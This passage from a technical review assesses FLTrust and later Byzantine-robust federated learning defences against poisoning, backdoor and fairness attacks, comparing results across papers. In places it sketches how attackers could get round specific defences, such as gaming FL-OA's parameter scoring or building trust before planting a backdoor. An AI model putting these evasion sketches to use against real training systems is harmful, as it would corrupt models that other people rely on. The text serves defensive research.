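| | Xie and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 1,200 genuine, 240 fake | 100, with 20% fake clients |
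| Share taking part in each round | 10% | 100% |
| Local training | one pass over about 50 images | one step on a batch of 256 images |
| Division of data | non-IID, $q = 0.5$ | IID |
| Rounds | about 2,500 or more | 275 |
| Accuracy lost by FLTrust | at least 15.84 points | 7.2 points |

Almost every difference favours FLTrust in Mouri's experiments. Their clients compute updates from about five times as many images, which reduces noise, and IID data bring honest updates closer to the root update. Their server uses all 100 root examples at once, since its batch size is 256. At a noise scale of 640, our earlier formula gives honest updates a score of 0.20 with these settings, compared with 0.05 when the clients and server both use batches of 32.

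The number of rounds may matter most, because PoisonedFL is designed to accumulate damage. By the same rough estimate, 275 rounds would move the model by about six root lengths instead of 57. Mouri's team also found PoisonedFL weak against the defences MultiKrum and FLAME, where it lowered the accuracy of each by less than five points on MNIST, while Xie's team report breaking both. The disagreement therefore goes beyond FLTrust and probably reflects the training setup or the implementation of the attack. Settling it would require running PoisonedFL for thousands of rounds under both sets of conditions.

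### XFED: attackers that do not coordinate

PoisonedFL's fake clients all push the global model in one direction. Mouri and colleagues asked whether attackers need to coordinate. In their attack, XFED, malware on each device acts alone, using only the local data and the global models it receives. It trains normally, then subtracts a vector whose length is based on the typical size of recent changes in the global model.

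When 20% of clients were malicious, the stronger version of the XFED attack lowered FLTrust's accuracy on MNIST by 7.4 points and that of four other defences by about 80 points each. On the other datasets, FLTrust lost between 1.8 and 8.8 points. The older Min-Max attack caused FLTrust's largest loss in the main comparison, 12.3 points on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes.

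The XFED paper's formulas define the vector that each malicious client subtracts in terms of the client's whole trained model, so the attack pulls the model's parameters towards zero. The resulting update can be partly perpendicular to the root update, so FLTrust may accept it. If each client instead subtracted a vector pointing along its honest update, the attack would do little more than remove some clients. The result would point either the same way as the honest update or exactly the opposite way. FLTrust would restore the first to full length and, as long as the honest update's score was positive, reject the second.

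The MNIST results also suggest that part of the loss was not due to the design of the attacks. FLTrust lost between 5.0 and 8.3 points under each of seven attacks based on quite different ideas, while Cao's team had found a loss of at most one point on MNIST-0.5. Mouri's team used a different network and a learning rate of 1, which may have made the model more sensitive to any disturbance.

Mouri's team tested up to 30% malicious clients, but not a majority. On that evidence, they recommend FLTrust wherever a company can collect a small clean dataset.

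### Attacks on fairness

Attackers may also try to make a model treat groups of people differently, which the trust score does not measure directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, combined attacks on accuracy and fairness into what they called a dual-facet attack. A malicious client attacks fairness by swapping the sensitive attribute in its records, such as race or gender, and training on the altered data, and it attacks accuracy by distorting its update. In the synchronous version, every attacker does both, while in the split version, some attack fairness and the rest attack accuracy.

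FLTrust was tested on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The server's clean data, most of it synthetic, was 5% of the size of the training set, and 20% of clients were malicious. The fairness gap in the table is the difference between African-American and other defendants in the share of actual positive cases that the model identifies. Accuracy is in percent.

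| | No attack | Swapped attribute only | Distorted updates only | Synchronous | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, IID | 64.5 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| Fairness gap, IID | 0.103 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.196 | 0.197 |
| Accuracy, non-IID | 64.6 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 63.2 |
| Fairness gap, non-IID | 0.200 | 0.196 | 0.240 | 0.206 | 0.217 |

Under the same attacks on IID data, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 65.6% to about 56%, while FLTrust's fell by about one percentage point. But FLTrust's fairness gap nearly doubled on the same data. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack can make the model much less fair without noticeably reducing its accuracy.

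The table only weakly supports that conclusion. On IID data, the gap widened almost as much when attackers only distorted their updates and left race unchanged. Li's team say this distortion multiplies the average honest update by a factor slightly above 1, which FLTrust's rescaling would cancel. On non-IID data, the gap was already 0.200 without an attack, and swapping the attribute did not increase it. The gap may vary a lot between training runs, since it changes so much for reasons unrelated to the swapped attribute.

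The concern is reasonable even so, because a client that alters only the race column still trains on mostly correct data, and its update can agree well with the root update. GuardFed, the defence proposed in the same paper, therefore adds a fairness measurement to the trust score.

### Backdoors that need no scaling

FLTrust's strongest result seems to be the 2021 one on backdoors, in which the Scaling attack failed with 95% of clients malicious. The five honest clients must have had nearly all the weight for the backdoor to stay out of the model, so the poisoned updates must have scored close to zero or below.

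The share of poisoned data may explain this. If each malicious client adds a triggered copy of every example it holds, half its data are poisoned. Its score falls to zero when the poisoned half moves its update against the root direction as far as the clean half moves it along that direction. Rejecting the update could then make later rejections more likely, because a model that has not learned the backdoor still makes large errors on the triggered examples, and these errors produce large gradients.

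An attacker can avoid this by poisoning fewer examples and sending updates of ordinary length. Such backdoors had a success rate of 4.0% in the sketch experiment, where half the clients were malicious, but 93% in Tusar and Sazid's study, where two of ten were. The 95% figure therefore applies to the Scaling attack on handwritten digits, not to backdoors generally.

### What a tolerated majority means in practice

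A company deciding whether to use FLTrust can compare it with a model trained only on the server's root data. On MNIST-0.5, that model's error was 0.21.

The 2021 results under the older attacks are good by this standard. With 90% of clients malicious, the updates from the ten honest clients still brought FLTrust's error close to FedAvg's 0.04. Mouri's MNIST model had an error of about 0.12 under XFED, also well below 0.21, although the networks differ and only 20% of the clients were malicious.

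PoisonedFL gives a much worse result. Adding its minimum effect of 15.84 percentage points to FLTrust's usual error of 0.05 gives about 0.21, the same error as when the server trains alone. The settings differ here too, but the comparison suggests that 17% fake clients could cancel the whole benefit of federated learning on this task, or leave the model worse than one the server trained alone.

In the hospital experiments of Molodtsov and colleagues, the type of attack mattered a great deal. FLTrust was unharmed when three of five hospitals flipped their labels, but when four of five used inner-product manipulation, it did hardly better than the server could have done alone. Li and colleagues do not report what the server could achieve alone on COMPAS, so it is unclear from their results whether the clients were still useful.

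FLTrust compares less favourably with training on the server's data alone when the attack is a backdoor. The clean root data doesn't contain the trigger, so a model trained only on that data has no backdoor. Under FLTrust, any client the server admits can add one, even if most clients are honest.

A server can check for the worst failures by setting aside a second batch of clean examples and using them to compare the federated model with one trained on the root data alone. With 100 test examples, an error rate of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the server can distinguish it from 0.05. This test would reveal a ruined model but not a backdoor, because none of the clean examples would contain the trigger.

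## Variants that change the scoring or the weighting

Many later rules keep FLTrust's root dataset but change how the server uses it to judge clients. Most respond to two weaknesses in FLTrust. It gives low scores to honest clients with unusual data, and when it accepts an update, it keeps the part perpendicular to the server's own update, however harmful. Each variant adds its own assumption, and so far only its designers seem to have tested it. For example, Xiao and colleagues describe two earlier variants, FLTG and FLEST, but include neither in their experiments.

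### Bending updates towards the root update

Xiao's team objects that a trust score changes an update's weight but doesn't correct its direction, and that a score of zero discards the whole update, even when it comes from an honest client.

Their method, BR-DRAG, rescales each client update to the length of the root update, as FLTrust does, and then mixes it with the root update:

$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\bar g_i + \lambda_i\, g_0, \qquad \lambda_i = b\,(1 - c_i)$$

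Here $\bar g_i$ is the rescaled update, $c_i$ is its cosine with the root update, and $b$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The further an update points away from the root update, the more of the root update the server mixes in. The server then takes a plain average of the $v_i$, so every client has the same weight. The experiments used $b = 0.5$, which has the following effect on a single update. Lengths are in multiples of the root update's length.

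| Cosine with root update | Share of root update mixed in | Progress in root direction | Sideways part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| −0.6 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| −1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

In the round worked by hand earlier, BR-DRAG would give a global update of (1.37, −0.34), which is slightly closer in direction to the honest average than FLTrust's (1.29, −0.40).

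By our own calculation, BR-DRAG also has a guarantee that FLTrust lacks. With $b = 0.5$, each client's progress in the root direction is $(1 + c_i^2)/2$ times the root update's length, so the global update always covers at least half that length. It also stays within 0.77 root lengths of the root update, whatever the clients send. The discussion of Cao and Lai's distance test showed that any limit below one root length is enough for convergence when the loss is strongly convex and the root update is exact. In that ideal case, BR-DRAG would converge even if every client were malicious, though a server training alone could converge faster.

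Attackers also cannot gain weight by outscoring honest clients. If 20% of clients are malicious, they can push the model sideways by at most 0.13 root lengths, compared with 0.6 under FLTrust in the earlier example, where honest clients scored only 0.05 each.

However, BR-DRAG depends much more on the root dataset than FLTrust does. If honest clients' updates have cosines near 0.1 with the root update, the root update makes up 45% of what the server averages, and its noise doesn't cancel because the server mixes the same root update into every client's update. Cao's team had found that adding the root update to FLTrust's average, as if it came from one more client, made the results worse, and BR-DRAG gives it far more influence than that.

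Xiao's team used 3,000 root examples by default. They call this consistent with FLTrust's choice, but it is thirty times the 100 examples that Cao and colleagues used. The 40 clients shared CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an average of 1,250 each, so the server held more data than a typical client. BR-DRAG therefore adds the assumption of a large root dataset, although its designers say it needs nothing beyond what FLTrust does.

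### Testing BR-DRAG against FLTrust

In each round of these experiments, the server drew 10 of the 40 clients, and each took five steps on batches of 10 examples. When 30% of clients were malicious and reversed their updates, BR-DRAG was 13.4% and 9.8% more accurate than FLTrust on two divisions of CIFAR-10. BR-DRAG still converged when 60% were malicious.

Reversed updates are an easy test for BR-DRAG. Suppose an honest update has a cosine of 0.3 with the root update, so its reverse has a cosine of −0.3. After the server mixes each with the root update, both contribute the same progress in the root update's direction, 0.55 times its length. The server therefore turns much of the attack into extra training on the root data. BR-DRAG also remained more stable than competing methods under the Min-Max attack and a stricter version of it, Min-Sum. These results are better evidence because the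 attackers disguise their updates as honest ones.

There is a more serious problem with the comparison. For the FLTrust baseline, Xiao and colleagues print the formula

$$\max(0, c_i)\, \lVert g_i \rVert\, \frac{g_0}{\lVert g_0 \rVert}$$

which replaces each client update with a multiple of the root update. A model trained this way would move only in the root direction and learn nothing from the clients' data except how far to go. Elsewhere in the paper they describe FLTrust correctly, so the formula may be a misprint. If their code follows it, the reported gains are not gains over FLTrust.

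Xiao's team also tested a version of BR-DRAG in which they replaced only the mixing step with FLTrust's trust score, so that each client contributed $\max(0, c_i)\,\bar g_i$. Unmodified BR-DRAG did better under reversed updates on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. The team concludes that correcting an update's direction works better than reducing its weight.

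The swapped-in rule isn't FLTrust, because the server divides by the number of clients instead of the sum of the scores. Suppose all clients are honest and have a cosine of 0.3. FLTrust would then move the model along the root update by 0.3 times that update's length, BR-DRAG by 0.55 times, and the swapped-in rule by 0.09 times. Because its steps are about a sixth as long as BR-DRAG's, the swapped-in rule will look worse after the same number of rounds, even if its directions are just as good. Dividing by the sum of the scores would have made the test fair.

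Further tests varied the root dataset while the attackers injected noise. One used between 2,000 and 6,000 root examples. Accuracy fell as the dataset shrank, as expected for a method that relies heavily on that data. The team did not try sizes close to 100 examples. Another test corrupted up to 10% of the root data. With 5% corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data.

In the third test, they removed three classes from BR-DRAG's root dataset, and BR-DRAG still beat FLTrust, which had the complete dataset. This result would be more impressive on CIFAR-10, where three classes are 30% of the total, than on CIFAR-100, where they are 3%. The dataset is CIFAR-100 in the text but CIFAR-10 in the figure's caption. The comparisons with FLTrust in the corruption and missing-class tests also rely on the doubtful baseline.

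BR-DRAG's convergence theorem covers non-convex losses and any malicious fraction. In its main case, however, $b$ comes from a formula that uses the malicious fraction and the cosines of the malicious updates, and the server knows neither. The formula gives the value 0.5 when every malicious update is the exact reverse of the root update. Other attacks would require a different $b$.

### A root dataset for each group of clients

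*FoggyTrust* keeps FLTrust's formula but applies it separately to groups of clients with similar data. Its designers argue that one root dataset cannot represent clients who differ widely, but that clients often fall into such groups. People in Wisconsin, for instance, may write much like one another but differently from people in Alabama. Each group gets an intermediate server, called a fog node, with its own root dataset.

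1. Clients send their updates to their group's fog node.
2. The fog node computes a root update from its own root dataset and combines the group's updates with FLTrust.
3. The fog nodes send the results to the central server, which combines them without any trust scores.

With $K$ groups of equal size and FedAvg at the top level, the global update is

$$g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{i \in k} TS_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_{i \in k} TS_i}$$

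where both $TS_i$ and $\bar g_i$ now depend on the root update of group $k$. The designers also tried SCAFFOLD at the top level, a method that estimates how each participant's updates drift from the average and corrects for it.

They tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The clients were divided into ten groups of ten by main class, which made up half of each client's examples. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

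| | FLTrust | FoggyTrust with FedAvg | FoggyTrust with SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Label flipping | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Krum attack | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Trim attack | 32.6 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Scaling attack | 50.4 | 52.1 | 55.6 |

The gains under the Krum and Trim attacks are large, 16 and 19 percentage points with FedAvg. But the FLTrust baseline did far worse than in 2021, when its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 80% and 82% with or without these attacks. The FoggyTrust paper used the published FLTrust code but could not reproduce those figures, and suggests that the original experiments may have used an undisclosed starting model or preprocessed the images. The results also raise doubts about FLTrust's robustness, since in this independent run it lost more than 20 points to two attacks that had barely affected it before.

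The two methods perform similarly on easier datasets. Under the Trim attack, FoggyTrust with FedAvg gained 3.3 points on MNIST but lost 1.6 on Fashion-MNIST, and its designers say training noise could explain part of such differences.

FoggyTrust is weaker when attackers poison the data and then train normally. On CIFAR-10, label flipping lowered FoggyTrust's accuracy by 4 points and FLTrust's by half a point, each compared with its own accuracy without an attack. The designers explain that updates from flipped labels look plausible and agree with one another, and that a fog node has only ten clients, so misjudging one matters more than it would among a hundred.

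Under this formula, the central server doesn't score the groups, so each group keeps its full share of the global update even if all its clients are malicious. An attacker who registers fake clients in one region could take over that region's share, although the fog node would still limit the length of their updates and reject any that opposed its root update. An attacker who knows how the groups form could choose which group to concentrate on.

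FoggyTrust also used ten times as much clean data as FLTrust. Each of its ten fog nodes had 100 root examples, while FLTrust had 100 in total. When the designers instead divided 100 examples among the fog nodes, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%, well below FLTrust's 95.2%. They also report slower convergence, possibly because a model soon fits ten examples closely, which shortens the root update and therefore every step. They did not test FLTrust with 1,000 root examples, so the gains on CIFAR-10 could come partly from the extra data.

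The most realistic test used wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in three African landscapes, with ten clients for each. Under the Trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while FoggyTrust's fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. Plain FedAvg was the most accurate, with or without an attack. The designers attribute this to differences within each landscape, such as weather, daylight and camera position. The root datasets were probably also too small, since each had 100 examples for 151 categories.

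Cao and colleagues had proposed a different hierarchy as future work, in which the server would trust some parts of the root dataset more than others. FoggyTrust divides the clients into groups, each with its own root dataset, and treats all the root datasets as equally trustworthy. A poisoned root dataset would corrupt only its group's tenth of the global update, but there are ten datasets to protect instead of one, and someone has to know which clients belong in the same group.

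### Scoring only some of the parameters

*FL-OA* changes the vector that the server compares with the root update. Its designers argue that comparisons between very long vectors become uninformative, so they score only the parameters that matter most. They measure the importance of parameter $j$ in client $i$'s update by

$$|g_i[j]| + \frac{\big|\,|g_i[j]| - m_j\,\big|}{m_j}$$

where $m_j$ is the median size of that parameter's change across clients. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A parameter is important if it changes a lot, or if its change is unusually large or small compared with other clients. The method keeps the top 30%, sets the rest of the update to zero, and takes the cosine with the root update as usual. It then rescales the complete update, including the 70% that it did not score, and adds it to the weighted average.

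An attacker could exploit this gap. In an example of our own, a model has ten parameters, and the root update and all honest updates raise each one by 1. A malicious client raises three parameters by 2 and lowers the other seven by 1. The formula ignores signs, so the three large changes have importance 3 and the seven reversed ones have importance 1. FL-OA therefore scores only the three harmless parameters and gives the client 0.55, the same score as an honest client. FLTrust would compare all ten parameters, get a cosine of −0.07, and reject the update.

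FL-OA makes two other changes. The first hands the audit to an outside organisation that already has suitable clean data. The main server forwards every client update to this organisation, which trains on its root dataset and returns the scores and rescaled updates. This helps a company that cannot collect root data itself, but the company must trust the auditor completely, because the auditor controls the model through the scores and updates it returns. The auditor also sees every client's update, which can reveal information about private data. The designers assume that the law and concern for its reputation will keep the auditor honest.

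The second change is to the clients' training. Each client blends in a gradient computed at a nearby point where the loss is slightly higher, which steers training towards flatter regions of the loss. It also uses a correction term based on its drift in earlier rounds. Both steps are meant to bring honest clients' updates closer together before the server scores them.

The ablation tests, which removed one part at a time, suggest that the training changes matter more than the scoring. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100 when half the clients were malicious. The malicious clients either sent random Gaussian noise or used Neurotoxin, an attack that confines the malicious update to selected parameters.

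| | Noise, IID | Noise, non-IID | Neurotoxin, IID | Neurotoxin, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 16.2 | 11.5 | 26.3 | 20.4 |
| FL-OA without the training changes | 33.3 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 31.8 |
| FL-OA scoring all parameters | 41.6 | 35.6 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| Full FL-OA | 43.0 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 41.2 |

Selecting parameters adds one to four points, and the training changes add about nine to thirteen. Without the training changes, FL-OA should be nearly the same rule as FLTrust, but a large gap remains between them, probably because of some other difference in the training setup. FL-OA was also 17 points more accurate than FLTrust on this dataset when nobody attacked, and its designers concede that accuracy under attack therefore does not directly measure how well each method defends.

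FL-OA usually loses less accuracy than FLTrust when the fraction of malicious clients rises from zero to half. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, FL-OA lost 12 points under a random-noise attack, compared with 32 for FLTrust. Under Neurotoxin, though, FL-OA lost 9.5 points and FLTrust lost 8.3.

In the most uneven division of CIFAR-10, the root dataset had 382 examples, 79% of them from one class, and FLTrust still reached 74% accuracy without an attack. Cao's team had found that the model did no better than guessing with 100 examples and nearly the same bias. If the FLTrust baseline used the same 382 examples, a larger root dataset may make up for a good deal of imbalance.

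The FL-OA paper proves a convergence theorem and concludes that the method is theoretically robust. The theorem has almost the same form as FLTrust's and the same flaw, a bound that grows with every round.

### Scoring each kernel separately

FLTrust gives each update a single score. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning via Cosine Similarity Aggregation* (2024) proposes CKADA, a finer test for image networks. These networks consist largely of kernels, small filters that each respond to one visual pattern. The server compares each kernel's gradient with its own gradient for the same kernel and discards those that are more than 90 degrees from its own. In the straight-line example, where the root update was (0.65, 0.4), a server that scored each parameter separately would keep the 0.6 from a client update of (0.6, −0.3) and drop the −0.3.

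In simulations with three well-known image networks and two attacks, CKADA's largest accuracy gains were 67% over other angle-based methods and 89% over distance-based ones.

Short vectors also make the test noisier. Chance alone moves the cosine of two vectors with $d$ entries by about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.33 for a kernel with 9 numbers and 0.04 for one with 576. If honest kernels have an expected cosine of 0.1, the server would wrongly discard more than a third of the small kernels but fewer than 1% of the large ones. Scoring by kernel or by layer is therefore reliable only if each piece is long enough, or the training data plentiful enough, for honest cosines to exceed this noise.

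### Using the root update only as a filter

In FLTrust, a biased root dataset distorts both which clients the server accepts and how much weight it gives them. *FLTG* (Wen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) uses the root update only to decide which clients to accept.

1. It discards every client update whose cosine with the root update is not above zero, as FLTrust does.
2. Among the rest, it picks as its reference the client that differs most in angle from the previous round's global model.
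3. It gives less weight to clients the more they resemble this reference.
4. It rescales the accepted updates to the root length and averages them.

In the round worked by hand, three updates pass the filter: the honest (3, 4) and (4, −3), and the malicious (5, −12). If the previous global model pointed along the first parameter, the malicious client would become the reference and get the least weight, and the honest (3, 4) would get the most. But the honest (4, −3) would also lose most of its weight, because its cosine with the malicious update is 0.86.

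Wen and colleagues report that FLTG beats existing methods when client data are extremely uneven and keeps working when more than half the clients are malicious. They tested it on datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10, against attackers who had full knowledge of the system.

FLTG adds the assumption that the accepted client furthest from the previous model is a good example of what to avoid. An attacker who knows the rule could sacrifice one client to become this reference by sending an update that leans strongly to one side. The other malicious clients would then lean to the opposite side and receive the highest weights. FLTG also keeps the cut-off at zero, so it still rejects honest clients that FLTrust would reject based on the root update.

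FLEST, which Xiao's team describe alongside FLTG, supplements the root update instead. It combines FLTrust's cosine score with a second score from K-means clustering and adjusts the balance between the two during training.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) groups clients by loss instead of using the angle of their updates. Like FLTrust, the method needs a trusted dataset at the server, and it requires only one honest client. The researchers report clear gains over Krum, MultiKrum, the median and the trimmed mean, but none of these rules uses clean server data, so the results don't show whether loss works better than angle.

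### Carrying trust over from earlier rounds

FLTrust discards each client's score after every round. Keeping the scores could help when training becomes noisy. In the earlier estimate with an expected cosine of 0.005, about 44% of honest clients fell below zero in any one round. If the server averaged each client's cosine over 100 rounds, chance variation would shrink tenfold and only about 6% of honest clients would have an average below zero.

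*FL-Defender* (2022) adds up similarities in this way. The server measures how closely each client's update matches the centre of all the updates and adds the result to the client's running total $H_i$. It then subtracts the first quartile of all the totals, sets negative values to zero and divides by the largest:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\max(0,\ H_i - Q_1)}{\max_k (H_k - Q_1)}$$

In any given round, about a quarter of the clients therefore get no weight, even if all are honest. The method needs no root dataset, but it assumes that the centre lies among the honest clients, so it cannot be expected to withstand a malicious majority.

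Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, criticises FLTrust for judging each round separately, because attackers can adapt to a fixed test. In Palit's method, the server multiplies a client's trust by

$$1 - \lambda A_i + \eta\, C_i$$

after each round, where $A_i$ measures how suspicious the update looked, $C_i$ measures how useful it was, and $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set the strength of each. The suspicion score draws on the update's direction, its length and its effect on accuracy on a small validation set at the server. A program trained by trial and error then decides whether to raise, lower or hold each client's trust.

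The results are poor for such an elaborate system. On CIFAR-10, with ten clients and 20% of them malicious, the model reached 61.5% accuracy, but the backdoor still worked 41% of the time. The method scored 0.53 at ranking malicious clients below honest ones, where guessing would score 0.5. With more uneven data, accuracy fell to 46% and the backdoor's success rate rose to 61%. Palit compares the trained program with three simpler controllers, including one that acts at random. These are not rival defences, so the comparison does not show a gain over FLTrust.

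Memory also depends on the same clients returning. A system that draws a few hundred phones from millions may select each one only once or twice, and an attacker whose clients have lost the server's trust can register new ones. An attacker can also have its clients behave honestly until they have built up a good record, then use that trust to plant a backdoor.

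## Versions for asynchronous, serverless and encrypted training

Besides clean root data, FLTrust requires every client in a round to start from the same global model, and it requires one server that holds the root data and can read each client's update. Many federated systems don't meet all of these conditions, and researchers have adapted the idea of a trusted reference to each case.

### Updates that arrive late

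A server running FLTrust waits for all the clients it has selected, so the slowest one determines how long each round takes. In asynchronous training, the setting for which Xie's team built Zeno++, the server applies each update when it arrives and sends the new model back to that client. *AFLGuard* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta trains models this way. The drawback is that a slow client computes its update from a model that the server has since changed, perhaps many times.

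When the server processes one update at a time, FLTrust's weighted average has no effect, because that update gets all the weight. Only the cut-off and the rescaling would still matter, and a server using just those two is essentially running Zeno++.

AFLGuard, by three of FLTrust's four designers, keeps the root dataset but replaces both steps with a distance test like Cao and Lai's. The server accepts a client update if its distance from the latest root update is at most $\lambda$ times the root update's length, where $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\xi$ in Cao and Lai's test.

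The server applies accepted updates at their original length and discards the rest. In the experiments, it recomputed $g_0$ only once every ten updates, so this reference could also be out of date.

Fang's team set $\lambda$ to 1.5 or 1.8, depending on the dataset. If an update is as long as the root update, the server accepts it up to about 97 degrees from the root update with $\lambda = 1.5$, and up to about 128 degrees with $\lambda = 1.8$. AFLGuard is more lenient than FLTrust about direction, which suits late and noisy updates. But it rejects long updates instead of shrinking them as FLTrust does. With $\lambda = 1.5$, it rejects any update more than 2.5 times as long as the root update, even one in exactly the same direction.

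The team proves a theorem for any number of malicious clients, in the same form as FLTrust's. By our calculation, its factor per round can be below 1 only if $\lambda < \mu/L$, and $\mu/L$ is never above 1. Every $\lambda$ in the main experiments is above this limit, even for the artificial regression problem that the team included to match the theory. With $\lambda = 1.5$, an update that points in the opposite direction to the root update passes the test if it is at most half as long.

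The measured results are good. The table gives test errors when 20% of clients are malicious and updates arrive up to ten steps late. The server had 100 root examples, half of them from one class. For the backdoor attack, the second number is the attack success rate.

| | MNIST, Zeno++ | MNIST, AFLGuard | CIFAR-10, Zeno++ | CIFAR-10, AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
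| Label flipping | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Reversed and enlarged updates | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Backdoor | 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.01 | 0.49 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.01 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

With up to 45% of clients malicious, AFLGuard's error on MNIST stayed close to that of training with no attack and no defense. The team did not test a malicious majority. Client delays of up to 50 steps made almost no difference to the error.

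AFLGuard also tolerated a badly unbalanced root dataset. When all 100 root examples showed the same digit, its error without an attack was 0.11, compared with 0.88 for Zeno++. However, the team chose $\lambda$ using 200 more clean examples, drawn evenly from all ten digits. A company with those examples could have used them as its root dataset.

Some of the attacks were also easy for a distance test to catch. In the attack with reversed updates, each malicious client multiplied its update by −10, which puts it about 11 root lengths away from a similar root update. A subtler attacker would stay just inside the limit. If $a$ is the cosine between the root update and the ideal direction, the worst update that the server accepts sets the model back by $\lambda - a$ root lengths, while an honest one advances it by $a$. By our own estimate, which ignores delays, attackers can then stop progress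 if they make up a share $a/\lambda$ of the clients. With $\lambda = 1.5$ and the earlier noise estimate for batches of 32, this share falls from 38% at a noise scale of 64 to 22% at 256. For FLTrust, it falls from about 48% to 10%, so AFLGuard may tolerate a larger share of attackers late in training.

Later tests were much less favourable to AFLGuard. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of AFLGuard's designers, tested five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, and their success rates against AFLGuard ranged from 17% to 32%. The Scaling attack reached 26%, although a similar attack had reached 1% in 2022. On CIFAR-100, the Min-Max attack raised AFLGuard's error from 0.43 to 0.92. An unbalanced root dataset cannot explain these results, because this time the root examples were a fair sample of the clients' data.

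Gao's team propose a defence without root data. The server keeps each client's past updates and checks whether a new one has changed unusually fast relative to the change in the global model. It then estimates what every other client would send now, and takes the median of the estimates and the new update. On CIFAR-10, this kept all five backdoors at or below 10%. But the median brings back the need for an honest majority. The estimates are also rough. On Fashion-MNIST, their error was still 59% of the true update's length late in training.

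*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) also works without server data, by grouping similar updates. Gao and colleagues classify it as only partly asynchronous, since the server still waits for a batch. In *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that any defence based on model similarity will struggle when clients' data and devices differ.

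### Training without a server

In decentralised training, each client sends its model to its neighbours in a network and combines the models it receives with its own. No server holds a root dataset, but an honest client can trust its own training, so it can use its data as the root dataset and its model as the reference. This gives the client the outside information that a rule needs to withstand a malicious majority. An honest client's data are clean, but they may be very unbalanced.

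Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, turn this idea into a rule called BALANCE. In round $t$ of $T$, client $i$ trains its model to get $w_i$, receives $w_j$ from each neighbour, and accepts it if

$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert w_i \rVert$$

It averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own model, which gets a weight of $\alpha$. With the paper's settings ($\gamma = 0.3$, $\kappa = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$), the permitted distance shrinks from 30% of the length of the client's model to 11% by the end of training, because honest models should come closer together as they converge.

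The main experiments had 20 clients, four of them malicious, and each client had ten neighbours. About 80% of each client's digits belonged to one class. The table gives the highest error of any honest client on MNIST, with the highest backdoor success rate after the slash.

| | No attack | Krum attack | Trim attack | Backdoor | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.90 |
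| Median | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.01 | 0.66 |
| FLTrust, adapted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.10 / 0.73 | 0.10 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.11 |

A client that trained alone had an error of up to 0.29, so cooperating with BALANCE was still worthwhile under every attack in the table.

The comparison with FLTrust is weak because the adapted version compares whole models instead of updates. Models that began from the same starting point usually have a high cosine even if their latest updates point in opposite directions. For example, if two models move from $(10, 10)$ to $(11, 10)$ and $(9, 10)$, their updates have a cosine of −1, but the models have a cosine of 0.99. Checking that the cosine is positive therefore excludes very few attackers. The adapted version also gives all accepted models the same weight. Its error of 0.10 without an attack suggests that clients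 accepted most honest neighbours with different data, although Fang and colleagues blame its failure on clients rejecting those neighbours.

The team reports that BALANCE withstood the adaptive attack even when 16 of the 20 clients (80%) were malicious. At that level, at least seven of an honest client's ten neighbours were attackers. No other rule in the comparison withstood even a 50% malicious fraction.

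This result depends on the attack, because the rule allows a lot of damage. If a client accepted all ten neighbours and seven malicious ones were at the maximum permitted distance, those seven could move the client's model by about a tenth of its length in the first round. An attack that pushed in the same direction every round, as PoisonedFL does, would be a harder test.

The convergence theorem for BALANCE does not rule out such damage either. Unlike in FLTrust's theorem, the factor that multiplies the error each round is below 1, but the error that remains is proportional to $\gamma$ and inversely proportional to the learning rate. By our calculation, the theorem gives a tighter bound than its own assumptions already imply only if neighbours can shift a model by less than a quarter of the longest possible training step. With the MNIST settings, that would require some gradients to be more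 than 2,000 times as long as the model's parameter vector.

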